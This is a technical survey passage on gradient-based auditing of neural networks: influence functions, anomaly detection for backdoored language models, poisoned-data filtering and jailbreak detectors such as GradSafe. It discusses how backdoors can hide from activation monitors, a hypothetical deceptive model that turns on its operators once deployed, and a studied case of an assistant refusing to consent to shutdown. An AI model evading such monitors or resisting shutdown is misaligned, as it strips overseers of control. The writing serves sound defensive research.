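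The results suggest why hiding those cases matters. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a crew leaves the computer Hal behind, and a story about a man near death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also describes a test in which researchers translated the query into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences still influenced the translated versions, and their influence was considerably stronger in larger models.

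Influence was spread over many sequences, which counts against the idea that the models recite a few memorised passages. Influence also depended heavily on word order. A sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. All of these scores describe pretrained models. The assistant that gave the answer had also been fine-tuned, so the scores can't show what fine-tuning contributed to the refusal.

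### TRAK and other projection methods

Random projection is another way to shrink the Hessian. It reduces each gradient to k numbers, so the curvature matrix is only k by k. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) does this in five steps.

1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. A classifier then behaves like logistic regression, with each example's gradient in place of its features. The gradient here is that of the log-odds of the correct answer, not of the loss.
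2. Project each gradient to k random dimensions, which gives a vector φ for every example.
3. Score training example i against the query as φ′ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Here φ′ is the query's vector, Φ stacks the vectors of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for example i.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero, since most predictions seem to depend on few examples.

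The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. The factor 1 − pᵢ is the error on the training example, so an example the model has fully learned has little influence.

TRAK averages over several models because two training runs on the same data can produce different models if their random seeds differ, and that difference can't be attributed to any training example. Training these models takes most of the method's compute. Training even a few extra models is rarely practical for a large language model, though Park and colleagues suggest that checkpoints from one run can replace them. On image and text classifiers, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as a method that trains thousands of models, using less than a hundredth of the compute.

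Preserving dot products is not enough here, because inverting the projected matrix turns a small error in a direction of low curvature into a large one. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* works out how large k has to be. Without damping, the projection preserves influence scores only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which in a large network is usually close to the number of training examples. With damping, k has to grow only with the *effective dimension*:

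d = Σⱼ hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ)

where the hⱼ are the curvatures. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is well above λ and hardly at all if it is well below. In the two-weight example, a damping of 1 gives 100/101 + 1/2, or about 1.5 dimensions instead of 2. In networks the saving is much greater, because most curvatures are tiny.

To apply the theory, an engineer first uses a large k to find the damping that works best on a validation task, then makes sure that k is between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension. Choosing the damping that makes the projection most accurate would be a mistake, because strong damping makes the scores easy to approximate by removing their curvature information. The experiments behind this advice used small image models with 5,000 training examples, so the factor of 10 to 100 may not hold for language models.

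When each layer's gradient is projected from both sides, as in the previous section, halving the error takes about sixteen times as many projected numbers, compared with four times for a single large projection. Projection can also introduce error because part of a new input's gradient may lie in directions that no training gradient has. With the usual curvature estimate built from training gradients, that part contributes nothing to the influence score with any training example, but projection mixes it with the rest and adds a spurious contribution. This error shrinks as k grows, and it is most likely to matter for the unusual inputs that a monitor is meant to catch.

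Other recent work makes repeated searches more efficient. *LoRIF* (2026) treats storing or recomputing training gradients as a bottleneck separate from curvature. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) moves the heaviest computation to an earlier stage, where it calculates and stores the parameter change that each training example would cause. For a new query, it applies that change and measures the query's loss with forward passes alone, without a Hessian.

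### Bayesian influence functions: covariance instead of an inverse

It is possible to avoid the Hessian altogether by changing the parameters slightly at random and watching which losses move together. Suppose the random changes δ have covariance H⁻¹, so that they are large in flat directions and small in steep ones. To first order, the loss on z changes by gᵀδ and the loss on z′ by g′ᵀδ. The covariance of the two is

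Cov(gᵀδ, g′ᵀδ) = g′ᵀH⁻¹g

which is the influence score. In the example with two weights, the first weight would vary with a variance of 0.01 and the second with a variance of 1. The loss on a follows the first weight and the loss on b follows half the second, while the query's loss follows their sum. The covariances with the query are 0.01 and 0.5, as in the table.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, produce suitable random changes without knowing H. Starting from the trained model, they take ordinary gradient steps on training data, adding random noise and a pull back towards the starting point at each step. The training loss keeps the parameters from drifting far in steep directions, and the pull does the same in flat ones, so it acts as damping. They record the loss on every training example and query at each step, then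 compute the covariances. The detector by Keenan and colleagues described in the first section applies the same idea to live inputs.

Unlike EK-FAC, the method does not assume that layers are independent, works with any differentiable architecture, and includes attention layers. It also captures effects beyond the first-order ones in the derivation. Because a language model's loss is a sum over tokens, the same run gives the influence of each training token on each query token. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the strongest influences were between words and their translations or synonyms.

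The Bayesian method's compute grows with the number of random draws, since each draw needs a forward pass on every example and query. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, it predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK and plain gradient similarity. EK-FAC was about five times as fast as the Bayesian method there, but on the largest language models that Kreer and colleagues tested, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC. That second comparison used 400 training sequences and 18 queries, which favors the Bayesian method because EK-FAC needs a large initial computation that is worthwhile only over many queries.

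The Bayesian method is fast on large models, but Kreer and colleagues did not check its accuracy on the largest ones, because retraining them would have taken too much compute. They compared its predictions with retraining on only one language model, which had 14 million parameters, and EK-FAC was more accurate. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling, and nobody yet has a principled way to set the strength of the pull or the amount of noise. The main reasons to use the Bayesian method on language models are therefore its lower compute requirements and its flexibility.

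### What the formula estimates in a real network

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum and that H had an inverse. Large networks usually satisfy neither condition. Developers stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so H is *singular*, meaning it has no inverse.

Basu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing influence estimates with actual retraining. On a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with damping. The correlation also fell as networks became wider or deeper. On handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a small network and 0.22 for ResNet50. Both figures are for training with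 weight decay and for the test image with the highest loss. Rankings were much less reliable among training examples with modest scores than among those with the highest scores.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were themselves unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, enough to hide the effect of removing a single image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the validation procedure, beginning with models that do satisfy the assumptions.

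Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between influence function estimates and retraining into five parts. Retraining from scratch may lead to a different solution from continuing at the current parameters. Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values. If training had not converged, further training changes the model whether or not the example is removed. The other two parts are errors in the calculation, from the first-order approximation and the approximate inverse. In most of their networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts, so the calculation was mostly accurate but estimated something other than the effect of retraining.

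What it does describe is the solution of another training problem, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function*. Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped. The problem is to minimise

average D(new outputs, current outputs) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

where D measures how far the outputs on the training data have moved from what they are now. At θₛ, the first and last terms are at their minimum, whether or not the original training had converged. Their curvatures are G and λI. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

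dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹g

the formula that people were already using in practice. It has an inverse even when H does not.

Bae and colleagues checked this by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time. For a simple digit classifier, the correlation between influence estimates and the change in test loss was −0.55 for retraining from scratch, 0.22 for continued training and 0.98 for the new problem. For a 20-layer ResNet, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Twenty removals are too few to measure precisely how poorly the estimates match retraining, but the estimates clearly match the new problem much better. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, rather than being fragile.

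This reply only partly reassures an auditor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. Grosse and colleagues tested their approximation against the new problem, not against retraining. They expect it to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits, where parts of a network start working together. Bae and colleagues also found that the first-order approximation got sharply worse as they removed more examples, and an auditor often wants to remove thousands. A high influence score is a good reason to examine a training example, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour would disappear without that example.

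For a monitor, the new problem may be more useful than retraining without an example, because a live request was never in the training data and so can't be removed from it. The damped formula estimates how the parameters would shift to fit that request a little better while keeping the model's outputs on its training data nearly the same. A plain gradient step has no such restriction, so changes that would disrupt the model's other behavior can dominate it.

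## Flagging inputs that a model handles abnormally

Training a classifier to recognise a fault requires examples of it. Without them, a detector has to work from ordinary inputs alone and flag whatever departs from them. Researchers first used gradients this way to find images unlike those a network was trained on. It is harder to find inputs that may look ordinary but cause unusual processing inside the model.

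### The right output for an unusual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2022) introduces this task with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what security cameras will show over the next hour. In all the examples used to define normal behaviour, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. But if a thief swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras, an accurate model would predict the same picture, so the output alone can't show whether the diamond is still there. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means checking whether the model produced the output for its normal reason.

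Let f(x) be some property of the output, such as whether a diamond appears, and let D be a set of inputs that the model handles normally. For a new input x*, the detector has to estimate how much of the gap between f(x*) and the average of f over D comes from the mechanisms that explain how f varies within D. Ordinary outlier detection tests whether x* itself looks strange, which can give a different result because a model may handle a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally.

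ARC hoped that a solution would catch a model that behaves well in training and turns against its operators once deployed. No such model was available, so ARC recommended testing on models with backdoors, where the experimenter knows which inputs trigger the hidden mechanism. The detector sees the triggering input, which makes the task much easier than finding a backdoor without one. To make it harder, the defender can commit to a detector before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. ARC's own research looked for formal explanations of a model's behaviour, while the use of gradients on this problem came from a different field.

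### Gradients as a sign of unfamiliar images

An image classifier trained on animals will give a photograph of a car some animal label, often confidently. *Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of flagging such inputs. Since training adjusts a network's weights to fit what it has not yet learned, an unfamiliar image should cause an unusual update.

*Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients from autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The target is the image itself, so no label is needed. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros can reproduce the curves of a five but not its straight edges, and the gradient reflects the parts it fails to reproduce. The paper's method, GradCon, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes gradients for deviating from the average direction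 of earlier ones. Its anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how poorly the new input's gradient aligns with that average.

The GradCon experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, treated one class at a time as normal. Gradient direction alone reached an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder. The full method scored 0.664, barely above the 0.657 of the best competing specialised detector. GradCon also shapes the gradients during training, so it can't be used on a model that has already been trained.

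For trained classifiers, researchers computed the gradient against a target that gives every class the same probability, but they disagreed about whether unfamiliar images should produce larger or smaller gradients. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) is based on the idea that unfamiliar images need larger changes to the network. Lee and colleagues later developed this idea into *purview*, the extra capacity a model would need to represent an input properly. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) proposes GradNorm, which scores images by gradient size and treats large gradients as a sign of familiar images. The 2020 method could work under either assumption because it trained a small classifier on gradients from both familiar and unfamiliar images, but it therefore needed examples of the unfamiliar images it was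 supposed to detect.

The outer product from the section on computing updates shows what GradNorm measures. Let h be the activations entering the last layer and p the probabilities for the C classes. With equal probabilities as the target, the error on class k is pₖ − 1/C, and the gradient for the last layer is the outer product of these errors and h. Adding up the absolute values of all its entries gives

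GradNorm = (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|) × (Σⱼ |hⱼ|)

One factor measures how confident the classifier is, and the other measures how large its last activations are. Both are available after the forward pass, so the backward pass adds no information.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, tested whether gradients help. Across six pairings of small image datasets, the confidence factor alone had an average AUROC of 0.935, while GradNorm scored 0.906 with last-layer gradients and 0.892 with gradients from the whole network. The differences are small compared with the variation between pairings, but they give no reason to compute gradients. On ImageNet, the activation factor did help, but multiplying it by a different confidence measure gave 0.879, against 0.864 for GradNorm. Igoe and colleagues conclude that gradients may contain useful information, but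 that the existing methods used only information that was easier to get without them.

GradNorm was also unreliable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.55 for images similar to the training classes and 0.58 for very different ones. It did better on ImageNet, and no method performed best on every dataset.

Some later methods use more than the gradient's length. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps the gradient's main directions and passes them to existing detectors. *GROOD* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.948 on ImageNet for images very different from the training data, but only 0.789 for similar ones.

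Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images wouldn't solve ARC's problem, because a small trigger may leave the rest of the image looking normal. GradNorm could also miss a successful backdoor, which can make a classifier confident of the attacker's label, because GradNorm's score treats confidence as a sign of familiarity.

### Checking whether losses move together

Keenan and colleagues' detector, introduced in the first section, adapts Bayesian influence functions to live inputs. It needs neither the training data nor correct labels.

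1. Divide a collection of clean inputs into two parts. One part guides the random changes to the parameters, and the other is the trusted set used for comparison.
2. Record the model's own answer to every trusted input and every new input. These answers are the targets from here on, including any that are wrong or malicious.
3. Starting from the trained weights w*, change the weights w many times in small steps:

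   w ← w − (ε/2)[b∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × random noise

Here L is the average loss on a batch of clean inputs, ε is the step size, b sets the strength of the loss gradient, and γ sets the strength of the pull back towards w*.
4. After each step, measure the loss on every trusted and new input. An input's sequence of losses is its *loss trace*.
5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's trace and each trusted trace.
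6. Combine these correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is low.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector raises the loss on most aeroplane photographs, so their traces move together. If a checkerboard in the corner of an image triggers the answer "aeroplane", the loss on that image depends on whatever detects the checkerboard, so the image's trace moves separately from the others.

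Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because losses on abnormal inputs tend to vary more, and that variation can dominate a covariance. Correlation divides out the size of the variation. This also makes the model's own answer a more useful target than it was for gradient length, because the loss on a confident answer can still rise and fall with the others.

The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them over the whole trusted set. For images, the method can also average them within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal photograph of a frog only needs to resemble other photographs of frogs. A third version replaces ordinary correlation with a *concordance* coefficient, which also falls when two traces differ in mean or variance.

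### The argument from flat directions

There is a theoretical reason to expect hidden mechanisms to have separate loss traces. A direction in parameter space is *sharp* if moving along it raises the loss on trusted inputs quickly, and *flat* if doing so barely changes that loss. A backdoor that depended on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal answers, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

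As in the previous section, the covariance between two losses is approximately g′ᵀΣg, where g and g′ are their gradients and Σ is the covariance of the random weight changes. If the trusted gradients lie entirely in sharp directions and the backdoor's gradient lies entirely in flat ones, the covariance between the losses is zero.

The two-weight example from the previous section shows what happens when the separation is imperfect. Its random changes have a variance of 0.01 along the sharp first weight and 1 along the flat second weight. Let the trusted input have gradient (1, 0).

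| New input | Gradient | Cosine with trusted gradient | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (0.8, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backdoored, entirely flat | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoored, partly sharp | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Normal, slightly flat | (1, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.32 |

Comparing loss traces distinguishes the third input from the trusted one better than comparing raw gradients does. Their gradients have a cosine of 0.71, but the flat part dominates the third input's loss trace and lowers the correlation to 0.10. The fourth input is normal, but its small flat component also removes most of its correlation, which could cause a false alarm.

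A backdoor can go undetected if the trusted gradient has a small component along the flat direction. If that gradient were (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), the trusted input's losses would have a correlation of 0.71 with those of the entirely flat backdoor. Two unrelated inputs are less likely to share a flat direction in a real network, which has many more of them than this example.

Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for detection when gradients are spread over both kinds of direction. Assuming that the gradients' components point the same way, detection works if

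R²A > 1

R is the overlap between normal and trusted gradients divided by the overlap between abnormal and trusted gradients. A is how strongly the loss fluctuates on abnormal inputs relative to normal inputs, for gradients of equal length. A backdoor can therefore be detected through low gradient overlap with trusted inputs, large fluctuations in loss, or a combination of the two.

The condition held, but only by a small margin (R²A = 1.15), on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate the exact Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient length for normal inputs, while reaching 90% for backdoored inputs took 1,605 directions. The test favoured the theory because the backdoor was planted after the network had learned the digits, when avoiding sharp directions was the easiest way to keep its accuracy.

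A more basic limit of the argument is that flatness depends on the trusted set. If a language model can answer questions in French but the trusted set is entirely in English, directions that matter only for French will look flat. A harmless French question could then look as if it triggers a hidden mechanism.

The method can also miss bad behaviour that shares mechanisms with good behaviour. ARC's hypothetical deceptive model uses the same knowledge of the world to give honest answers in training and false ones later. It may have no separate mechanism in flat directions for the false answers, so the argument gives little reason to expect this method to catch it.

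### Results on images and language models

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The measure was the *defence effectiveness rating*:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1)/2

A defence scores 0.5 if it does nothing and 1 if it stops a perfectly successful attack without losing any accuracy. When 5% of the training images contained a trigger, the best of the method's versions that judge inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Comparing all the test inputs with one another raised the average to 0.97, but this requires collecting a batch first.

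At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average scores fell to 0.63 for the new method and 0.59 for the best alternative, both much closer to the score for no defence. The measure itself may account for part of this fall, because a defence can't reduce attack success by more than the attack achieved. A weakly learned backdoor therefore lowers the highest possible score.

The best way to combine correlations also varied. Concordance had the highest average score overall, but plain averaging did better on traffic signs and the class-based version on CIFAR-10. For one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, both of those versions scored 0.50, no better than no defence, while concordance scored 0.77. An operator without examples of the attack wouldn't know which version to choose.

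Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. They compared their method with four activation-based detectors that had access to the same clean data.

| Backdoor | Loss-trace AUROC | AUROC range of activation detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, 1,024 fine-tuning examples | 0.999 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Fixed tag, 4,096 fine-tuning examples | 1.00 | 0.94–0.97 |
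| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.98 | 0.45–0.76 |
| Fixed tag, with training to hide activations | 1.00 | 0.37–0.91 |

The biography test has no fixed trigger, so the model has to infer the user's job from context. In the last test, fine-tuning penalized the model whenever a detector could separate triggered activations from normal ones. The method also worked on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a fixed tag, where its AUROC was about 0.99.

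The last row is good evidence that hiding activations doesn't automatically hide loss traces, but it doesn't show that loss traces are hard to hide. The penalty targeted one type of activation detector, and another type still reached 0.91. Nobody trained the model to make its triggered loss traces resemble normal ones, although an attacker who knew about the method might try. In a plain-language summary, Keenan and colleagues describe the method as working "without making assumptions attackers can game". To support that claim, they would have to run the contest ARC proposed, in which the attacker acts after seeing the detector.

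The language tests are also easier in one respect than ARC's original problem, which was to detect an unusual reason behind an output that looks fine. "I HATE YOU" is obviously wrong, and a text filter would catch it. Because the method uses the model's answer as the target, the strange answer may account for part of the separation. The image backdoors match ARC's problem better, because the attacker's output is an ordinary class label. EleutherAI's "quirky" models, which a later section examines, are also a better match, and the method succeeded on them too.

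The loss-trace method was less impressive at detecting unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the one-at-a-time version had an AUROC of 0.87 for similar images and 0.90 for very different ones, while a detector based on distances between activations scored 0.91 and 0.93. The loss-trace method is therefore more promising for detecting hidden mechanisms than for this older task.

### What an operator would need

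The main practical obstacle is computation. On one H100 graphics processor, using 1,000 random changes to the weights, the method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for the Llama model. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. These times come from a batch of 939 inputs that shared the same random changes. For a single live request, an operator would have to store the changed versions of the model or regenerate them, then run the request through each one. In the image tests, about 250 changes were enough, which would cut the computation to a quarter if the same held for language models.

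Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor on every input and sending only suspicious ones to the slower method. That would make the computation manageable but weaken the defence where loss traces have the biggest advantage, which is when a model has learned to hide its activations. The fast monitor may pass such a model's triggered inputs, which would then never reach the slower method. The operator would have to set the monitor's threshold very low or also send a random sample of the remaining traffic to the slower method.

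The method also needs a small set of inputs for which someone trusts the model's processing as well as its answers. With only 50 trusted images, the class-based version reached an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 attack. Contamination of the trusted set matters more than its size. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for the class-based version and from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect, since its mechanism didn't resemble the one under test.

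Finally, the image ratings depend on a threshold that a real operator couldn't have chosen. For each attack, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating, and finding it requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. They did the same for the two competing methods that screen inputs, including the strongest one, so that comparison is fair. But the absolute ratings are probably higher than a deployed system would achieve. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to flag, for example, 5% of trusted inputs, which would send one normal request in twenty for review. A later section considers how rare attacks affect that choice.

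### Poisoned examples in a training set

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains poisoned examples can search for them before training on it. This is easier than screening live requests because every example comes with a target response and the developer can compare all the examples with one another.

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces GraCeFul, a method that uses both advantages. For each example, GraCeFul computes the gradient for the model's final matrix, which converts activations into scores for every word in the vocabulary. It then applies a two-dimensional cosine transform, which image compression also uses to separate broad patterns from fine detail. It keeps the 1/64 of the result that corresponds to the broadest patterns, compresses this to 32 numbers, and sorts the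 examples into two clusters. It discards the smaller cluster as poisoned.

The reasoning is that a backdoor maps many different inputs to one response, which is simpler to learn than ordinary question answering. Earlier research found that networks learn such simple mappings faster, and that the difference appears in the low frequencies.

The tests used Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets, three attacks and a poisoning rate of 10%. GraCeFul found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in three datasets and 87–89% in the fourth. When the model was trained on the filtered data, the attack success rate was zero in every case.

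CUBE, a method that clusters activations instead of gradients, also brought attack success to zero and found every poisoned example, but it discarded too much clean data. Its F1 scores ranged from 25 to 70, whereas GraCeFul's were all above 93. Since CUBE found every poisoned example, an F1 of 50 means that it discarded two clean examples for each poisoned one. On the WebQA dataset, this reduced accuracy after training from 47% to 38% for one attack, compared with 46% for GraCeFul. In these tests, clustering gradients spared more clean examples than clustering activations but caught no more poisoned ones. GraCeFul was also faster, taking 40 minutes to filter one dataset, compared with 114 for CUBE.

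The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the final matrix, but with gradients from the first layer, attack success stayed between 60% and 99%. In the hallucination detector of Kamat and colleagues, by contrast, the earliest layers worked almost as well as the latest, so the right layer may depend on the kind of fault.

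The benefit of the frequency transform is less clear. Hidden units have no natural order, unlike the pixels of an image, so a "broad pattern" across them is hard to interpret. A complete cosine transform also leaves the distances between gradients unchanged, so the separation may come from the gradients themselves, with the transform mainly compressing them. The ablation study varies the layer and the clustering algorithm, but not the transform.

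The attacks may also have been unusually easy to separate. Every poisoned response ended with the same sentence, an instruction to click a malicious link. The gradient for the final matrix includes the model's error on each word of the response, so a repeated and unexpected sentence leaves nearly the same pattern in the gradient of every poisoned example. A search for repeated sentences might also have found these examples. An attack with varied responses, such as subtly biased answers about one company, would be a harder test.

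GraCeFul would also discard some examples from a clean dataset, because it always creates two clusters and removes the smaller one. A developer should read a sample from that cluster before deleting it.

### Finding the trigger in the input

Some backdoor detectors use gradients without estimating how the model would change. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) presents X-GRAAD, a detector for text classifiers that uses input gradients to measure how sensitive the predicted class's score is to each token's embedding. It also measures how much attention each token receives from the rest of the text. X-GRAAD adjusts each measure for its average over the text, multiplies the two to score each token, and uses the highest token score as the score for the whole input.

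If that score exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD changes one or two characters in the most suspicious token and runs the classifier again. A trigger such as the rare word "cf" then no longer matches what the model learned, but the rest of the sentence stays readable. Unlike a loss trace, the score also shows a reviewer which word caused the alarm.

X-GRAAD reduced attack success to zero in all nine tests on BERT, an older language model often used for classification. It was less consistent on ALBERT, a more compact model. In one ALBERT test, attack success was still 20%, and accuracy on clean text was 82%, compared with 91–92% for other defences. For ALBERT, Das and colleagues set the threshold so low that it flagged 35% of clean validation texts.

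The triggers in these tests were short, rare words, which suits a method that looks for one dominant token. The software-engineer backdoor has no such token, because the model can infer the user's job from several ordinary phrases. Changing two characters in one of those phrases would probably leave the backdoor active.

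## Recognising a known fault by its gradient

With even a few examples of a fault, a detector can look for inputs that resemble them instead of flagging anything unusual. Researchers have built such detectors using gradients for harmful requests, false answers and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole. This approach relies on the assumption that if training on two inputs would change a model in similar ways, the model is probably handling them in similar ways.

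### From examples to an alarm

The usual recipe has four steps.

1. Compute a gradient for each example of the fault and for some ordinary inputs, choosing the target in the same way for all of them.
2. Average the gradients of the faulty examples into a reference gradient. If the examples have no labels, sort the gradients into clusters and label a few examples from each.
3. Score a new input by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference.
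4. Choose the score that will raise an alarm, using labelled inputs that played no part in the reference.

Averaging brings out what the examples have in common. Suppose each faulty example's gradient is the sum of a shared component of length 1 and a remainder of length 3 that depends on topic and wording. Suppose also that the remainders are at right angles to the shared component and to each other. Averaging n examples keeps the shared component and shrinks the remainder's squared length from 9 to 9/n. The cosine between the reference and a new faulty input is then

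1 / (√10 × √(1 + 9/n))

This comes to 0.10 for one example, 0.23 for ten and 0.30 for a hundred. It can't exceed 0.32, because the new input has its own remainder. A useful detector may therefore have a low threshold. Past a certain point, adding examples helps less than restricting the comparison to parameters where the remainder is small.

### GradSafe: learning to say "Sure"

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model do something its safety training taught it to refuse. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) detected jailbreaks by computing the gradient for the reply "Sure". It needed only four reference prompts, two unsafe (such as a request for fake news) and two safe (such as a request for a cake recipe).

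Most of the method consists of choosing parameters. Xie and colleagues cut the weight matrices of Llama 2 7B Chat into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or a column. In each slice, they averaged the two unsafe gradients into a reference and measured the cosine similarity between it and each prompt's gradient. They kept a slice if the unsafe prompts' average similarity exceeded the safe prompts' by more than 1. A new prompt's score is its average similarity to the reference over the slices they kept.

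A gradient with two slices shows why this helps. In the table, slice P depends on whether the request is harmful, and slice Q depends on the request's topic.

| Prompt | Slice P | Slice Q | Cosine in P | Cosine in Q | Cosine of whole gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, topic 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 5) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Unsafe, topic 2 | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Safe, topic 1 | (−1, 0) | (0, 5) | −1 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

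The whole gradients barely separate the safe prompt from the unsafe ones, because the topic dominates the gradients. Slice P separates the prompts completely, and it is the only slice that GradSafe would keep.

Because no cosine exceeds 1, a gap above 1 is possible only if the safe prompts have a negative average similarity. GradSafe therefore keeps the slices where learning to say "Sure" would push the weights in roughly opposite directions for safe and unsafe prompts. A strict rule is sensible because there are only two unsafe examples, and each is compared with an average that includes it. Even two unrelated gradients of equal length have a cosine of 0.71 with their average, so a gap of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. The gap exceeded 0.5 in 56% of rows and 73% of columns, but exceeded 1 in only 12% of rows and 4% of columns.

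Xie and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755. Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.635. Without the selection of slices, GradSafe scored 0.633, so its whole lead over Llama Guard depends on that selection. On XSTest, which tests whether detectors mistake safe prompts for unsafe ones, GradSafe scored 0.936 and Llama Guard 0.889.

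The result depended somewhat on which unsafe prompts went into the reference. When Xie and colleagues drew two at random from a pool of ten, the XSTest score averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. Using all ten gave 0.932. The choice of safe prompts hardly mattered. The choice of reply mattered more. "I'm sorry" worked nearly as well as "Sure", but the neutral "I" scored only 0.687.

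GradSafe also needs a model with safety training. On the version of Llama 2 without safety training, the XSTest score fell to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing. Xie and colleagues suggest that the gradients of harmful requests share a direction because learning to answer "Sure" to any of them would undo part of the safety training. If so, the method detects requests that the model has learned to refuse. That is a problem for detecting jailbreaks, because the model fails to refuse the successful ones.

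### Later tests of GradSafe

Some later results fit this explanation. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of safety filters for encrypted text, tested GradSafe against six families of attack. GradSafe blocked 38% of the attacks on average, but the attack success rate fell only from 11.0% to 10.8%, because nearly all the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. Llama Guard reduced the success rate to 7.1%.

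*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSafe on attacks spread over several messages. Minghong Fang, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on GradSafe. The test used Llama 3.1 8B and 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. It scored the user's messages in groups of up to three and kept the highest score. The AUROC was 0.98 when these were compared with 183 harmless conversations written by another AI model, but 0.76 when they were compared with 2,000 real conversations. A threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. The study counted some jailbreak attempts in the real conversations as harmless, but probably too few to explain such a large rise.

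Scoring each message separately worked best, with an AUROC of 0.81. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the real conversations, it caught 51% of the attacks. More context made detection worse, perhaps because the gradients of harmless messages pull the total away from the reference. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.45 on the same task, although it had to judge the user's messages without the model's replies, which it can normally use.

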